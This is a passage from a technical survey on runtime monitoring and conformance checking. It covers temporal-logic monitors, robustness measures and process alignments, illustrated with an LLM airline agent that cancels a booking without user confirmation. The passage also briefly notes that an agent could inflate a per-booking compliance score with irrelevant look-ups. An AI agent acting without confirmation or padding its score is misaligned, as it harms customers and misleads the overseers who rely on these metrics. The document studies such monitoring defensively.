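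Tables also allow amounts to be added up. The MonPoly paper includes a fraud rule under which no user may withdraw more than $10,000 within 30 days. In its sample log, Alice withdraws $6,000 on day 10 and again on day 30, and MonPoly reports her with a total of $12,000. Charlie's two withdrawals total $11,000 but are 40 days apart, so he doesn't break the rule. The formula has to record the position of each withdrawal, because a table is a set and Alice's two identical rows would otherwise merge into one.

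The memory needed depends on the rule. For the ten-minute rule, S holds one row for each booking confirmed in the last ten minutes. With no upper time limit, S would keep every booking ever confirmed. Basin, Klaedtke and colleagues (2008) prove in *Runtime Monitoring of Metric First-order Temporal Properties* that the number of stored rows is at most a polynomial in the number of different values seen so far, if the number of consecutive positions sharing a timestamp is limited. A long run over the same few bookings therefore does not by itself fill the memory.

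### Deadlines

If the airline requires the look-up within ten minutes of the cancellation, R2 becomes a safety rule, and its violations are

```
cancel(b) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,10m] lookup(b)
```

MonPoly postpones the answer for each cancellation until it has read enough of the trace. The agent looks up A in time, 540 seconds after cancelling it. The deadline for B is second 900, and the trace stops at second 780. In a live run, MonPoly would report B when it read the first entry with a timestamp after 900. It tracks time only through the timestamps of entries, so the report would be late if the system stopped logging for a while. For a finished log, MonPoly by default adds a final entry with the largest timestamp it can represent. This assumes that nothing else happened, and MonPoly then reports B.

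These monitors do not always give a verdict as early as an LTL3 monitor would. MonPoly uses the time limits in the formula to work out how long to wait, so it may wait longer than necessary. No algorithm could always give the verdict at the earliest possible moment. If a rule is impossible to satisfy, every trace violates it, so an ideal monitor would report the violation before the first event. It would have to recognise impossible rules, which is undecidable for MFOTL. MonPoly does eventually report every violation of a rule it can handle, as long as time keeps advancing.

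### Why every result must be a finite table

MonPoly cannot evaluate NOT confirm(b) on its own, because every string except the bookings confirmed at that moment satisfies it. In the ten-minute rule the negation is harmless. It only removes rows from the finite table of cancelled bookings. MonPoly therefore restricts how the parts of a formula may fit together:

- In "φ and not ψ", every free variable of ψ must also occur in φ. (A variable is free if no quantifier inside the formula covers it.)
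- In "φ or ψ", both sides must have the same free variables. Otherwise a single cancellation would satisfy "cancel(b) or refund(p)" for every possible payee p.
- In "φ since ψ" and "φ until ψ", every free variable of φ must also occur in ψ.
- "Until" and "eventually" need a finite upper time limit.

The restrictions can reject a sensible rule because of how someone has written it. In an example from the MonPoly paper, a manager must approve each published report within six days. The obvious formula is

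```
publish(r) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY[0,6] approve(m,r)
```

If nobody approves report r, the negation of this formula is true for r together with every possible value of m, so the table of violations is infinite. The absence of an approval does not single out any one manager. The user has to write the violation as

```
publish(r) AND NOT EVENTUALLY[0,6] EXISTS m. approve(m,r)
```

which leaves r as the only free variable. MonPoly checks formulas before it starts and names the part that causes the trouble. It also tries some rewriting of its own, but it does not find this repair.

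Some formulas can be repaired by adding a condition they already imply. The formula p(x) ∧ O[m,n] ¬q(x) has finitely many solutions because x must satisfy p now, but the part after O has infinitely many. The 2008 paper rewrites the formula as p(x) ∧ O[m,n] (¬q(x) ∧ F[m,n] p(x)). This keeps the same meaning, since p(x) is true now and now is between m and n time units after the earlier moment, but it makes the table for the part after O finite. The retrospective describes a separate, more general tool for translating formulas into an acceptable form.

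The original algorithm could also store infinite sets by representing them as automata. That version allows negation anywhere, but *A Formally Verified Monitor for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Schneider, Basin and colleagues) reports that it is orders of magnitude slower than the version that uses finite tables.

### Other designs

Parametric trace slicing, the method behind the Java tool JavaMOP, divides the trace by object and checks each object's slice with its own small monitor. The slice for booking A is "look up, confirm, cancel, look up", and the slice for B is "cancel". Each monitor can be an ordinary one without variables, such as the program that stored one bit for R1. This design suits rules that apply to each object separately, like "close every file you open". Engineers can write the rule for a single object in any notation they prefer, and the tool can delete a monitor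 when the monitored program no longer uses its object. Slicing is less convenient when a rule combines several objects, as the limit on a user's total withdrawals does.

Havelund's LogScope, which is related to slicing, keeps a set of active states that carry data. Each rover command creates a state that waits for that command to succeed. For R1, confirming A would create a state "A is confirmed", and cancelling B would be an error because B has no such state. LogScope generates monitors in C++, so engineers can run them alongside embedded software, for which many other tools are unsuitable.

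DejaVu is a monitor for first-order rules about the past. It encodes each value as a string of bits and represents a set of values as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph of a true-or-false function that determines whether a string belongs to the set. Swapping the true and false outcomes gives the set's complement, so "every booking not yet confirmed" is as easy to store as "every confirmed booking", and users can put negations anywhere in a rule. Basin, Dardinier and colleagues describe the speeds of DejaVu and MonPoly as incomparable in *A Formally Verified, Optimized Monitor for Metric First-Order Dynamic Logic*. DejaVu is a good choice for the untimed version of R1, or for a rule about the past that MonPoly rejects. But it has no operators for the future, and it needs a separate timed extension for the ten-minute limit. It reports where in the trace a violation occurred but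 doesn't list the values involved, so on the airline trace a user would have to look at the fourth event to learn that the booking was B.

In stream languages such as RTLola and TeSSLa, a specification defines new streams of values from the incoming ones, much as a spreadsheet column can depend on another column. An engineer might define a running average of a drone's speed and an alarm for when the average exceeds a limit. Stream languages are more natural than temporal logic for rules that are mostly arithmetic on sensor readings. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) considered both languages in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* before choosing MonPoly for recorded agent runs. They judged stream languages weaker at joining tables over arbitrary strings, which their rules needed to match payees and email recipients. An agent's tool calls consist mostly of names, identifiers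 and addresses, so MonPoly is probably the better default for rules like R1.

### What a machine-checked monitor guarantees

Monitors contain bugs like any other program. To reduce that risk, Schneider and colleagues wrote VeriMon, a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm, in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. The definitions and proofs take up about 3,000 lines. For formulas that meet the finite-table conditions, they prove two properties:

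- **Soundness.** If VeriMon outputs a position and a set of values, those values satisfy the formula at that position.
- **Eventual completeness.** If a position in the trace so far and a set of values satisfy the formula however the trace continues, VeriMon outputs them after reading some longer part of the trace.

When the formula is a negated rule, these properties prevent false alarms and missed violations, as judged by the formula and the recorded events. The second property does not guarantee that the alarm comes as early as possible.

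Isabelle generates the running program from the verified definitions. On a test formula, the first version processed about 4,000 events per second, compared with 23,000 for MonPoly. An LLM agent that makes a few tool calls a minute would stay far below either rate. The 2020 version by Basin, Dardinier and colleagues added sums and averages, regular expressions and faster algorithms, all with machine-checked proofs.

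VeriMon is also useful for testing other monitors. Schneider and colleagues generated thousands of random formulas and traces and compared the tools' outputs. They found two programming errors in MonPoly. MonPoly could report a violation at a position after the end of the log, and it gave wrong answers for certain formulas of the form α ∧ ¬(β S α) when the variables appeared in a different order in the two copies of α. The second error was in a heavily optimised part of the code. They also found three kinds of discrepancy in DejaVu, all in formulas with equalities, and considered these discrepancies less serious. Basin and colleagues later found more bugs in MonPoly the same way.

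The proof covers only part of the program. VeriMon reuses MonPoly's unverified code for reading formulas and logs, and about 130 lines of unverified code connect it to the verified part. An error in any of this unverified code could change the rule or the trace before the verified algorithm receives it. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the formula and events are correct, so it doesn't protect against a mistyped time limit or a confirmation missing from the log.

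## Measuring the margin of a numeric signal

The monitors described so far report only whether a trace satisfies a rule. For physical measurements such as speeds and distances, the margin by which the trace satisfies or violates the rule also matters. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2014), in *On-Line Monitoring for Temporal Logic Robustness*, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must reach 600 feet within five minutes of the take-off command. One minute before the deadline, an aircraft 10 feet short is less worrying than one 100 feet short, but these monitors would report "not yet decided" for both.

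Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković introduced in 2004, applies temporal operators to measurements like these. A trace is a signal x, which gives one or more numbers x(t) at each time t. The basic statements are comparisons of the form h(x(t)) ≥ 0, where the user chooses the function h. For example, "the distance d is at least 5 metres" becomes d(t) − 5 ≥ 0. The temporal operators can have time limits, as in MFOTL, but STL has no variables for objects such as bookings.

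Fainekos and Pappas, and then Donzé and Maler, gave each formula a number as well as a truth value. This number is the robustness value ρ(φ, t), which is the signed margin by which the signal satisfies or violates φ at time t. It builds up from the parts of the formula:

| Formula | Robustness value at time t |
|---|---|
| h(x) ≥ 0 | h(x(t)) |
| ¬φ | −ρ(φ, t) |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
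| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t) |
| G[a,b] φ | the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| F[a,b] φ | the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t+a to t+b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | the maximum, for t′ from t+a to t+b, of the smaller of ρ(ψ, t′) and the minimum of ρ(φ, t″) for t ≤ t″ < t′ |

Suppose a vehicle must always stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle, and the instrumentation measures distances of 9, 7, 5.5 and 6 metres. The margins are 4, 2, 0.5 and 1, and the rule's robustness value is the smallest of these, 0.5. If the third distance is 4 metres instead, its margin is −1, and so is the robustness value.

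The margin of an "until" formula takes more work to calculate. Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, use the formula (x ≥ 0) U[4,9] ¬(x ≥ 10), which requires x to stay at or above 0 until a moment between seconds 4 and 9 when it is below 10. Their signal has the values 3, 11, −2 and −3 at seconds 0, 5, 7 and 10, so only the measurements at seconds 5 and 7 fall within the time limits. At second 5, x is 1 too high, which gives a score of −1. At second 7, x is 12 below the limit of 10, but its lowest earlier value was only 3 above 0, so the score is the smaller number, 3. The formula's value is the higher of the two scores, 3. The standard algorithm fills a table with one row per measurement and one column per part of the formula, starting from the last measurement because earlier values depend on later ones.

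### What the value guarantees

Fainekos and Pappas proved that a signal satisfies the formula if ρ is positive and violates it if ρ is negative. A value of zero is inconclusive. They also proved that a disturbance smaller than |ρ| at every moment cannot change the verdict. In the first vehicle run, ρ is 0.5, so sensor errors of up to 0.4 metres could not have concealed a violation.

The second result holds because if each measurement of d is wrong by at most ε, so is each margin d − 5. Changing the sign of numbers, or taking their minimum or maximum, never increases the largest error. The value of the whole formula is therefore wrong by at most ε, and if ε is less than |ρ|, its sign stays the same.

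This works only if the margin of each comparison is a real distance. A user could write the vehicle rule as 2d − 10 ≥ 0, which is true in the same cases, and the margin would double although the tolerable sensor error had not changed. *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (Lindemann, Matni and Pappas, 2022) avoids this by defining the margin as the distance to the nearest point where the comparison switches between true and false.

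The value can also understate the true tolerance. For example, the formula "d ≥ 5 or d < 6" is true for every distance, so no disturbance can make it false. Yet at 5.5 metres both margins are 0.5, so the value is only 0.5. The exact tolerance is difficult to compute in general, because it requires the distance from the signal to the set of all signals with the opposite verdict. The recursive value is a lower bound on it that takes little computation.

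### Different runs with the same value

A vehicle that stays 4 metres from the obstacle for the whole run gets a value of −1, the same as the vehicle that came too close once. The minimum keeps only the worst moment, so the value doesn't show how long a violation lasted or how often it happened.

The value also depends on units when a rule combines different quantities. *Causality-Aided Falsification* (2017) uses the example of a car that must keep its speed below 120 and its engine below 4,780 revolutions per minute (rpm). Suppose the speed is 60 and the engine is running at 4,700 rpm. The margins are 60 and 80, so the speed determines the value, even though the engine is much closer to its limit in relative terms. If the engineer measures the engine in thousands of rpm, its margin becomes 0.08 and the engine determines the value. The sign is the same either way, so the verdict doesn't change,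 but a program that looks for violations by lowering the value may concentrate on the wrong limit. *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (2019) calls this the scale problem.

Dividing every margin by the same large number does not solve the problem of differing scales. In an example from *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023), this turns a robustness value of 45 into 45/2,100, or about 0.02, which suggests a near-violation although the speed is far from its limit. The paper instead divides by the range of one part of the rule. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) applies the function tanh to each margin, which maps it to a value between −1 and 1. For signals that stay between −3 and 3, the comparisons x ≥ 10 and x ≥ 10,000,000 then get nearly the same value, which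 is reasonable because both are always false. With either method, someone must still decide how many rpm matter as much as one unit of speed.

*Robust Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Discrete Average Space Robustness* (Lindemann and Dimarogonas, 2016) replaces the minimum in "always" with the mean, so the score no longer depends only on the worst moment. The vehicle that stays at 4 metres still scores −1, but the one with distances 9, 7, 4 and 6 now scores 1.5. This breaks the tie between the two runs, but it gives the second a positive score even though it violates the rule. Lindemann and Dimarogonas acknowledge that a positive average does not guarantee satisfaction, so they add separate constraints to their controller. They use the average mainly because it makes the controller's calculations much easier.

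Koll and colleagues average only some of the operators and keep half of the guarantee. When the standard value is positive, their score is also positive and no larger. Otherwise their score is zero, so it is the same for slight and severe violations. This hardly matters to testers who stop at the first violation. The averaged score in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) is more useful for finding the worst behaviour. It counts every violating stretch of both speed and rpm, and minimising it led to more severe violations than minimising the standard value. Each evaluation took 0.41 milliseconds, compared with 0.34 for the standard value.

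These robustness values don't measure how close a system came to missing a deadline. Suppose a car must reach a speed of 80 within ten seconds. One car reaches it after 2 seconds and another after 9.9, and both peak at 85 before the deadline. Both have a robustness value of 5, although the second car almost missed the deadline. Donzé and Maler therefore also defined time robustness, which measures how far the signal could shift in time before the verdict changed. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (2015) adds temporal operators that average the ordinary robustness value over a time interval, so that the score reflects margins in both value and time.

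### Monitoring before the signal is complete

While the system is still running, the robustness value of the whole run is unknown. *Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual solution of computing upper and lower bounds on the value the finished run could have. For each missing measurement, the monitor substitutes the largest and smallest possible margins. If the upper bound is negative, the run has violated the rule, and if the lower bound is positive, the run has satisfied it.

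The table applies this method to the second vehicle run, assuming the sensor measures distances from 0 to 100 metres and the run has four measurements. The last column belongs to a different method, causation monitoring.

| Distance | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict | Causation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −5 | 4 | not yet decided | 4 |
| 7 | −5 | 2 | not yet decided | 2 |
| 4 | −5 | −1 | violated | −1 |
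| 6 | −1 | −1 | violated | 1 |

The upper bound can only fall and the lower bound can only rise. After a violation, the monitor therefore does not show when the vehicle has moved away again, and a second violation changes its output only if it is worse than the first. Zhang and colleagues show this with a car that must keep its speed below 10. The car breaks the limit from time 20 to 35 and again from 40 to 45, but the upper bound drops to −5 at time 30 and stays there.

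The causation monitor instead measures how far the current moment is from contributing to a violation, called the causation distance. For a plain "always" rule, this is the current margin. Other rules connect several moments, such as one requiring a car to start decelerating within 5 time units whenever its speed exceeds 10. In one example, the speed passes 10 at time 20 and the car is still accelerating at time 25, which violates the rule. The causation distance is −3 at time 30, while the car is still accelerating, and 5 at time 35, after it has started to slow down. The method loses no information, because the lowest causation distance so far always equals the ordinary upper bound.

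Two other approaches give a single number during the run. Dokhanchi and colleagues add forecast measurements to those already taken and compute the value for the combined signal, so the result's accuracy depends on the forecast. The software in *RTAMT* (Ničković and Yamaguchi, 2020) waits until the time limits in the formula have passed, as MonPoly does, and then computes the exact value. Ničković and Yamaguchi used it on Toyota's Human Support Robot, with rules such as a minimum distance between two robots. Computing time is rarely an obstacle. One update of a simple "always" rule took 0.14 milliseconds when the rule covered 100 steps and 46 milliseconds when it covered a million.

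### Comparing a model with the real system

Engineers sometimes have a trusted model instead of a formula and want to know whether the real system behaves like it. They can give both the same input and compare the output signals. The simplest measure is the largest difference between the signals at any moment, but it exaggerates small delays. If a signal jumps from 0 to 100 in the model and makes the same jump a tenth of a second later in the real system, the largest difference is 100.

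One remedy is to allow a tolerance in time as well as in value. Two signals are then close if every point on each is less than τ away in time and less than ε away in value from some point on the other. This definition ignores order. Suppose the model briefly opens valve 1 and then valve 2, and the real system opens them in the opposite order. If all of this happens within τ, the signals count as close, although only the model's signal satisfies a rule that valve 1 opens first.

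The Skorokhod metric preserves order. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu (2015), in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric*, describe it as stretching and compressing the time axis of one signal until it fits the other. A retiming r is a continuous, strictly increasing function that matches each time t on signal y with a time r(t) on signal x. Its cost is the larger of

- the greatest shift in time, |r(t) − t|, and
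- the greatest remaining difference in value between x(r(t)) and y(t).

The Skorokhod distance between two signals is the smallest mismatch that any retiming can achieve, counting differences in both timing and value. Time and value have different units, so the engineer must first choose scales that make one unit of error in each equally undesirable.

Deshmukh and colleagues prove that if a signal x satisfies a formula and the Skorokhod distance between x and another signal y is less than δ, then y satisfies a relaxed version of the formula. A time limit [a, b] becomes [a − 2δ, b + 2δ], because the limit applies to the gap between two times and each may shift by up to δ. A requirement of d ≥ 5 becomes d ≥ 5 − δ. So if a simulated vehicle always keeps at least 5 metres away and the real one stays within a Skorokhod distance of 0.3 of it (in metres and seconds), the real vehicle always keeps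 at least 4.7 metres away. This holds only for the inputs that the engineers tried, because other inputs may produce larger differences.

Deshmukh and colleagues compared a continuous controller for an aircraft's pitch with digital versions that measured the aircraft at intervals. A distance of 1 meant an error of half a second or 0.08 radians, the most they would accept. Over about 100 simulations of each digital version, the largest distance they found was 0.012 with sampling every 0.01 seconds, 0.39 with sampling every 0.3 seconds and 1.51 with sampling every 0.5 seconds. In another study, two engine models differed only in their method of numerical integration. A search over inputs took 296 simulations to find one that produced a distance of 1.04, just above the limit.

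### Searching for violations

Testers can use the robustness value to look for inputs that make the system break a rule, a technique known as falsification. They simulate the system, compute the value and choose the next input to try to lower it. A negative value means they have found a violation. A true-or-false verdict would be much less helpful because it is the same for every input where the system obeys the rule.

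*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) tested this on benchmarks from an annual competition, using a language model to choose the inputs. One benchmark simulates a car with an automatic transmission for 50 seconds. Its input is seven throttle values and three brake values at evenly spaced times. One rule requires the speed to stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, so the robustness value is 120 minus the top speed in that period. Full throttle at the first three points and none afterwards gives a top speed of 119.6 and a robustness value of about 0.4. Full throttle throughout gives a top speed of 120.2 and a value of about −0.2, which violates the rule.

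After each simulation, the basic prompt gave the language model only the input numbers and the robustness value. Richer prompts added the rule and the names of the inputs and outputs, then samples of the output signals, and finally the moment that determined the robustness value. The table compares these prompts with random search and with FReaK, a specialised program that learns a simplified model of the system. It covers the speed rule, a rule about gear changes, and the rule that if the engine stays at or below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay at or below 35 for the first 4 seconds. Each cell gives the number of successful runs out of ten and the mean number of simulations in those runs.

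| Search method | Speed rule | Engine and speed rule | Gear rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 10 (74.4) | 1 (923) |
| FReaK | 10 (4.8) | 10 (7.4) | 10 (8.7) |
| GPT-5-nano, value only | 9 (25.2) | 7 (42.6) | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, with rule and names | 10 (1.4) | 9 (33.9) | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano, full prompt | 10 (1.2) | 10 (9.7) | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini, full prompt | 10 (1.0) | 10 (3.3) | 0 |

The language models had at most 100 simulations per run, while the other methods had up to 1,500. GPT-5-mini with the full prompt ranked first or tied for first on 14 of the study's 21 rules.

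These results are weaker evidence that the robustness value helps than they might seem. GPT-5-mini broke the speed rule on its first attempt every time, before it had received any value. It only had to know that a car with full throttle and no brake goes fast. On the engine and speed rule, the value alone seems to have given GPT-5-nano no advantage over random search. Judging by random search's mean of 74.4 simulations, about seven in ten runs limited to 100 simulations would succeed, and those would take about 40 simulations on average. GPT-5-nano did clearly better once the prompt also included the output signals and the moment that determined the value. The value alone probably helped GPT-5-nano on the speed rule, where random search never succeeded, although a language model that tends to try extreme inputs would also do well there without it.

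The gear rule was difficult because a gear is a whole number. The robustness value stays at fixed levels such as 0.5 while the throttle changes, so most small changes to the input give the search no direction. FReaK still found a violation in every run.

### Why tool calls rarely have a margin

Most of an LLM agent's trace resembles the gear signal more than the speed signal. It records facts that are either true or false, such as whether the agent cancelled booking B and whether the user confirmed it. If "true" were assigned 1 and "false" −1, the robustness value of R1 would always be 1 or −1, which adds nothing to the verdict. The difference between booking numbers is not a useful margin either, because cancelling the wrong booking is no less serious when its number is only one digit off. Deshmukh and colleagues set the distance between any two different sets of propositions to infinity.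 Under their metric, two traces of tool calls are a finite distance apart only if they contain the same events in the same order, though the timing may differ.

Some rules for agents involve quantities. The agent that looked up booking A 540 seconds after cancelling it met the ten-minute deadline with 60 seconds to spare. Alice, who withdrew $12,000 in one period, exceeded the $10,000 limit by $2,000. For rules about which steps occur and in what order, a more natural measure is the number of steps someone would have to add or remove to make the trace acceptable.

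## Measuring deviation in a sequence of actions

Companies often want to know how closely their staff follow an official procedure, such as the steps for approving a loan. Process mining researchers study such procedures through the logs of the software that handles them, and they use the term "conformance checking" for comparing a log with a procedure. *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) divides the techniques into three families: rule-based checks, token replay and alignments. Rule-based checks derive separate rules from the procedure, for example that one step must follow another or that two steps cannot both occur, and count how many a trace breaks. Token replay and alignments compare the trace with the whole procedure.

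Suppose the airline's procedure for cancelling a booking is "look up, confirm, cancel, look up". This is stricter than R1 and R2 together because it also requires a look-up at the start. Conformance checking normally treats each booking as a separate case with its own trace, so the airline trace splits into "look up, confirm, cancel, look up" for booking A and "cancel" for booking B.

### Token replay

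Token replay requires the procedure to be written as a Petri net, a diagram of *places* connected by *transitions*. Tokens in the places show how far the case has got. Each transition represents a step, and it consumes one token from every place that leads into it and produces one in every place that follows it. A transition with two places after it therefore starts two parallel branches. The airline's procedure is a single line of five places with four transitions between them. A token starts in the first place and should end in the last.

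The replay program goes through the trace and carries out the matching transitions. If a transition lacks a token, the program inserts one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the end it counts the tokens left over outside the final place. Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, give the usual score, called fitness:

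fitness = ½ (1 − m/c) + ½ (1 − r/p)

Here m is the number of missing tokens, c the number consumed, r the number remaining and p the number produced. The counts include producing the first token and consuming the last one. For booking A, the program produces and consumes five tokens with none missing or remaining, so the fitness is 1. For booking B, the program must insert one token before the cancellation and another in the final place. The starting token and the one produced by the cancellation remain. All four counts are 2, so the fitness is 0.

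Token replay doesn't look for the smallest set of errors that would explain a trace, so it tends to overstate the differences, according to *Scalable Alignment of Process Models and Event Logs* (2019). It can also understate them, because inserted tokens may make a later mistake look like a permitted step, a problem known as token flooding. Suppose the agent cancels B without asking and then looks it up twice. The second look-up is superfluous, but the unused starting token makes it possible, so the program inserts no token for it. The run gets a fitness of 0.75.

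### Alignments

An alignment matches the trace with one complete sequence that the procedure allows. Van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen, in *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis*, build it from three kinds of move:

- a **synchronous move**, where the next event in the trace matches the next step of the procedure,
- a **log move**, where the trace contains an event that the procedure does not allow at that point,
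- a **model move**, where the procedure requires a step that the trace lacks.

The standard cost function assigns 0 to a synchronous move and 1 to each of the other moves. An alignment is optimal if no other alignment of the same trace has a lower total cost. The optimal alignment for booking B is as follows, with a dash for a missing step.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
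| Trace | – | – | cancel | – |
| Procedure | look up | confirm | cancel | look up |
| Cost | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The total is 3. To turn costs into a score between 0 and 1, van der Aalst and colleagues divide by the cost of the worst case, in which nothing matches:

fitness = 1 − (cost of the optimal alignment) / (cost of the worst case)

In the worst case, every event in the trace is a log move and every step of the lowest-cost allowed sequence is a model move. For B this costs 1 + 4 = 5, so its fitness is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. Booking A costs 0 out of a possible 8. For a log with several cases, the formula adds the costs before dividing, so the two bookings together have a fitness of 1 − 3/13, or about 0.77. The run that cancelled B and looked it up twice costs 3 out of 7, so its fitness is 0.57, lower than the 0.75 from token replay.

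Alignment fitness counts partial matches, so it can be higher than the share of cases that followed the procedure exactly. In an example from van der Aalst and colleagues, only 455 of 1,391 reimbursement requests follow the procedure exactly, but the fitness is 0.8 because the other requests contain most of the required steps.

Booking B's score of 0.4 has a similar weakness, because the only step that counts as correct is the cancellation, which did the harm. The procedure assumes that every case ends in a cancellation, so the alignment treats B as a cancellation with three steps missing. Suppose the airline changes the procedure to allow a case with no steps, for customers who leave their booking alone. The best alignment for B is then a single log move, meaning the agent should not have cancelled. The worst case also has one deviation, so B's fitness falls to 0. But the joint fitness of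 A and B rises to 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, because the worst case now has fewer deviations for both bookings.

An engineer can also change the costs. Van der Aalst and colleagues note that skipping a payment may deserve a much higher cost than skipping a minor check. If the airline assigns a cost of 10 to a missing confirmation and 1 to any other deviation, B's total cost is 12 out of 14 and its fitness is 0.14. Costs can also depend on a tool call's arguments. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) assigns 0.5 when an agent calls the right tool with the wrong arguments and 1 when it calls a different tool. It converts a distance d into a score of exp(−d), which would give B's three missing steps a score of about 0.05.

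An alignment shows where the trace departs from the procedure, which a single score does not. In *Federated Conformance Checking*, Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025) align a purchase in which the goods and the invoice arrive before the company has sent the order. The alignment has a model move where the order should have been sent and a log move where it was sent.

However, there may be several optimal alignments. If the agent looks up a booking, cancels it, gets the confirmation and looks it up again, the confirmation is late in one optimal alignment and the cancellation is early in another. Each contains two deviations. A program that prints only one alignment chooses arbitrarily between two descriptions of the mistake.

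Alignments can also work online. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) mentions a variant that does not penalise steps missing from the end of an unfinished trace. Under this variant, when the agent cancels B, the optimal alignment treats the cancellation as a single log move and leaves the whole procedure for later, so the cost is 1. If the conversation then closes, the missing steps count too, and the cost rises to 3. The cost of an unfinished trace never falls as more events arrive, so any cost above 0 is already a definite finding, much like the verdict "violated".

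### Searching for the cheapest alignment

For a procedure without parallel branches, the search uses a grid whose rows are positions in the trace and whose columns are states of the procedure. A step down is a log move and a step to the right is a model move, and each adds 1 to the path's total. A diagonal step is a synchronous move, which adds 0 and is allowed only where the event matches the procedure's next step. Every path from the top left corner to the bottom right corner is an alignment, and a path with the lowest total is an optimal one. The grid for B has two rows and five columns, and its optimal path goes right twice, diagonally once and right once more.

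For a general Petri net, the program combines the trace and the net into a larger net, called the synchronous product, and searches its states for the path with the lowest total penalty. It usually uses the A* algorithm, which adds each partial path's penalty so far to an estimate of the remaining penalty that is never too high. The algorithm always extends the path with the lowest sum, so it can often ignore most of the states.

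Parallel branches make the search difficult because their numbers of states multiply. Ten parallel branches with four steps each have 5¹⁰ combined states, almost ten million. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that some of this difficulty is unavoidable when deciding whether a trace has an alignment below a given cost.

| Type of procedure | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Petri nets with at most one token per place | PSPACE-complete |
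| Petri nets without loops | NP-complete |
| Process trees (nested blocks for sequence, choice, repetition and parallel work) | NP-complete |
| Process trees without parallel blocks | polynomial time |
| Process trees in which each activity appears only once | polynomial time |
| Petri nets whose number of tokens never exceeds a fixed constant | polynomial time |

Checking one trace against a finite automaton takes only polynomial time. This is consistent with these results because a Petri net can be exponentially smaller than an automaton for the same set of traces, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the size of the automaton may take exponential time in the size of the net.

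The NP-hardness proofs use the known problem of deciding whether a string of letters can be formed by mixing given words, such as PETRI, TURING and GOEDEL, while keeping each word's letters in order. This is NP-hard when the number of words can grow, even if all the words are the same. A procedure with one parallel branch per word allows exactly these mixtures. It is therefore NP-hard to decide whether such a procedure allows a trace, and measuring how far the trace deviates is at least as hard.

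The airline's procedure has only one token, so finding an alignment is easy. The agent may handle many bookings at once, but the program can separate them by booking number and align each one on its own.

### The compliance score

Many policies for LLM agents are lists of rules that leave most of the procedure open, so there is no complete sequence to align with. Elkoussy and Perez score such policies directly. AgentLTL, their language for rules about tool calls, lets the user give each rule a positive weight. The compliance score of a trace, which they also use as a reward in training, is

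C = 1 − (total weight of the violated rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose R1, the rule about confirmation, has weight 3 and R2, the rule about the later look-up, has weight 1. In the airline trace, booking B violates both rules. If each rule counts once, the score is 1 − 4/4 = 0. If each rule counts once per booking, the total weight is 8 and B's violations account for 4, so the score is 1 − 4/8 = 0.5.

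The weights make no difference here because B breaks both rules. They would matter if the agent had looked up B after cancelling it, so that only R1 was broken:

| Weights of R1 and R2 | Each rule counts once | Each rule counts once per booking |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The same run scores anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, depending on the weights and the unit of counting chosen before it began. A compliance score therefore means little unless both are reported with it.

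Under AgentLTL's definition, a rule that begins "for all bookings" is a single rule, and one bad booking violates it. Counting per booking gives the agent credit for the good ones, but it can also hide a serious fault. If the agent handles 99 bookings correctly and then treats B as before, the score per booking is 0.99, while the score per rule is still 0. If every booking in the trace counts, an agent could also raise its score per booking by looking up bookings unrelated to the request, because both rules hold trivially for a booking that nobody cancels. Counting only cancelled bookings would prevent this.

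Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the choice of weights strongly affects the score. Equal weights can make the score brittle, because one early arithmetic mistake may produce wrong arguments in every later call and break many rules. They therefore sort their rules into six layers: the choice of tools, arguments copied from the prompt, the overall order of calls, the order within pairs of calls, the number of calls, and exact arguments. The three layers for order and number carry about 73% of the weight, and the layer for exact arguments carries little.

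This makes sense for their tests, which use arithmetic tools and check whether the agent follows the procedure. An airline might prefer nearly the opposite, since one wrong argument in a cancellation call can cancel another customer's booking.

### Place and severity

The table compares the measures on the airline trace, with weights of 3 and 1 for the compliance score.

| Measure | B alone | A and B | Place of the fault | Severity |
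|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on R1 and R2 | both violated | both violated | the event that settles each verdict | not measured |
| Token replay | 0 | 0.71 | places with missing or leftover tokens | number of such tokens |
| Alignment | 0.4 | 0.77 | each missing or extra step | cost of those steps |
| Compliance score, per rule | 0 | 0 | the broken rules | weights of those rules |
| Compliance score, per booking | 0 | 0.5 | the broken rules and the bookings | weights of those rules |

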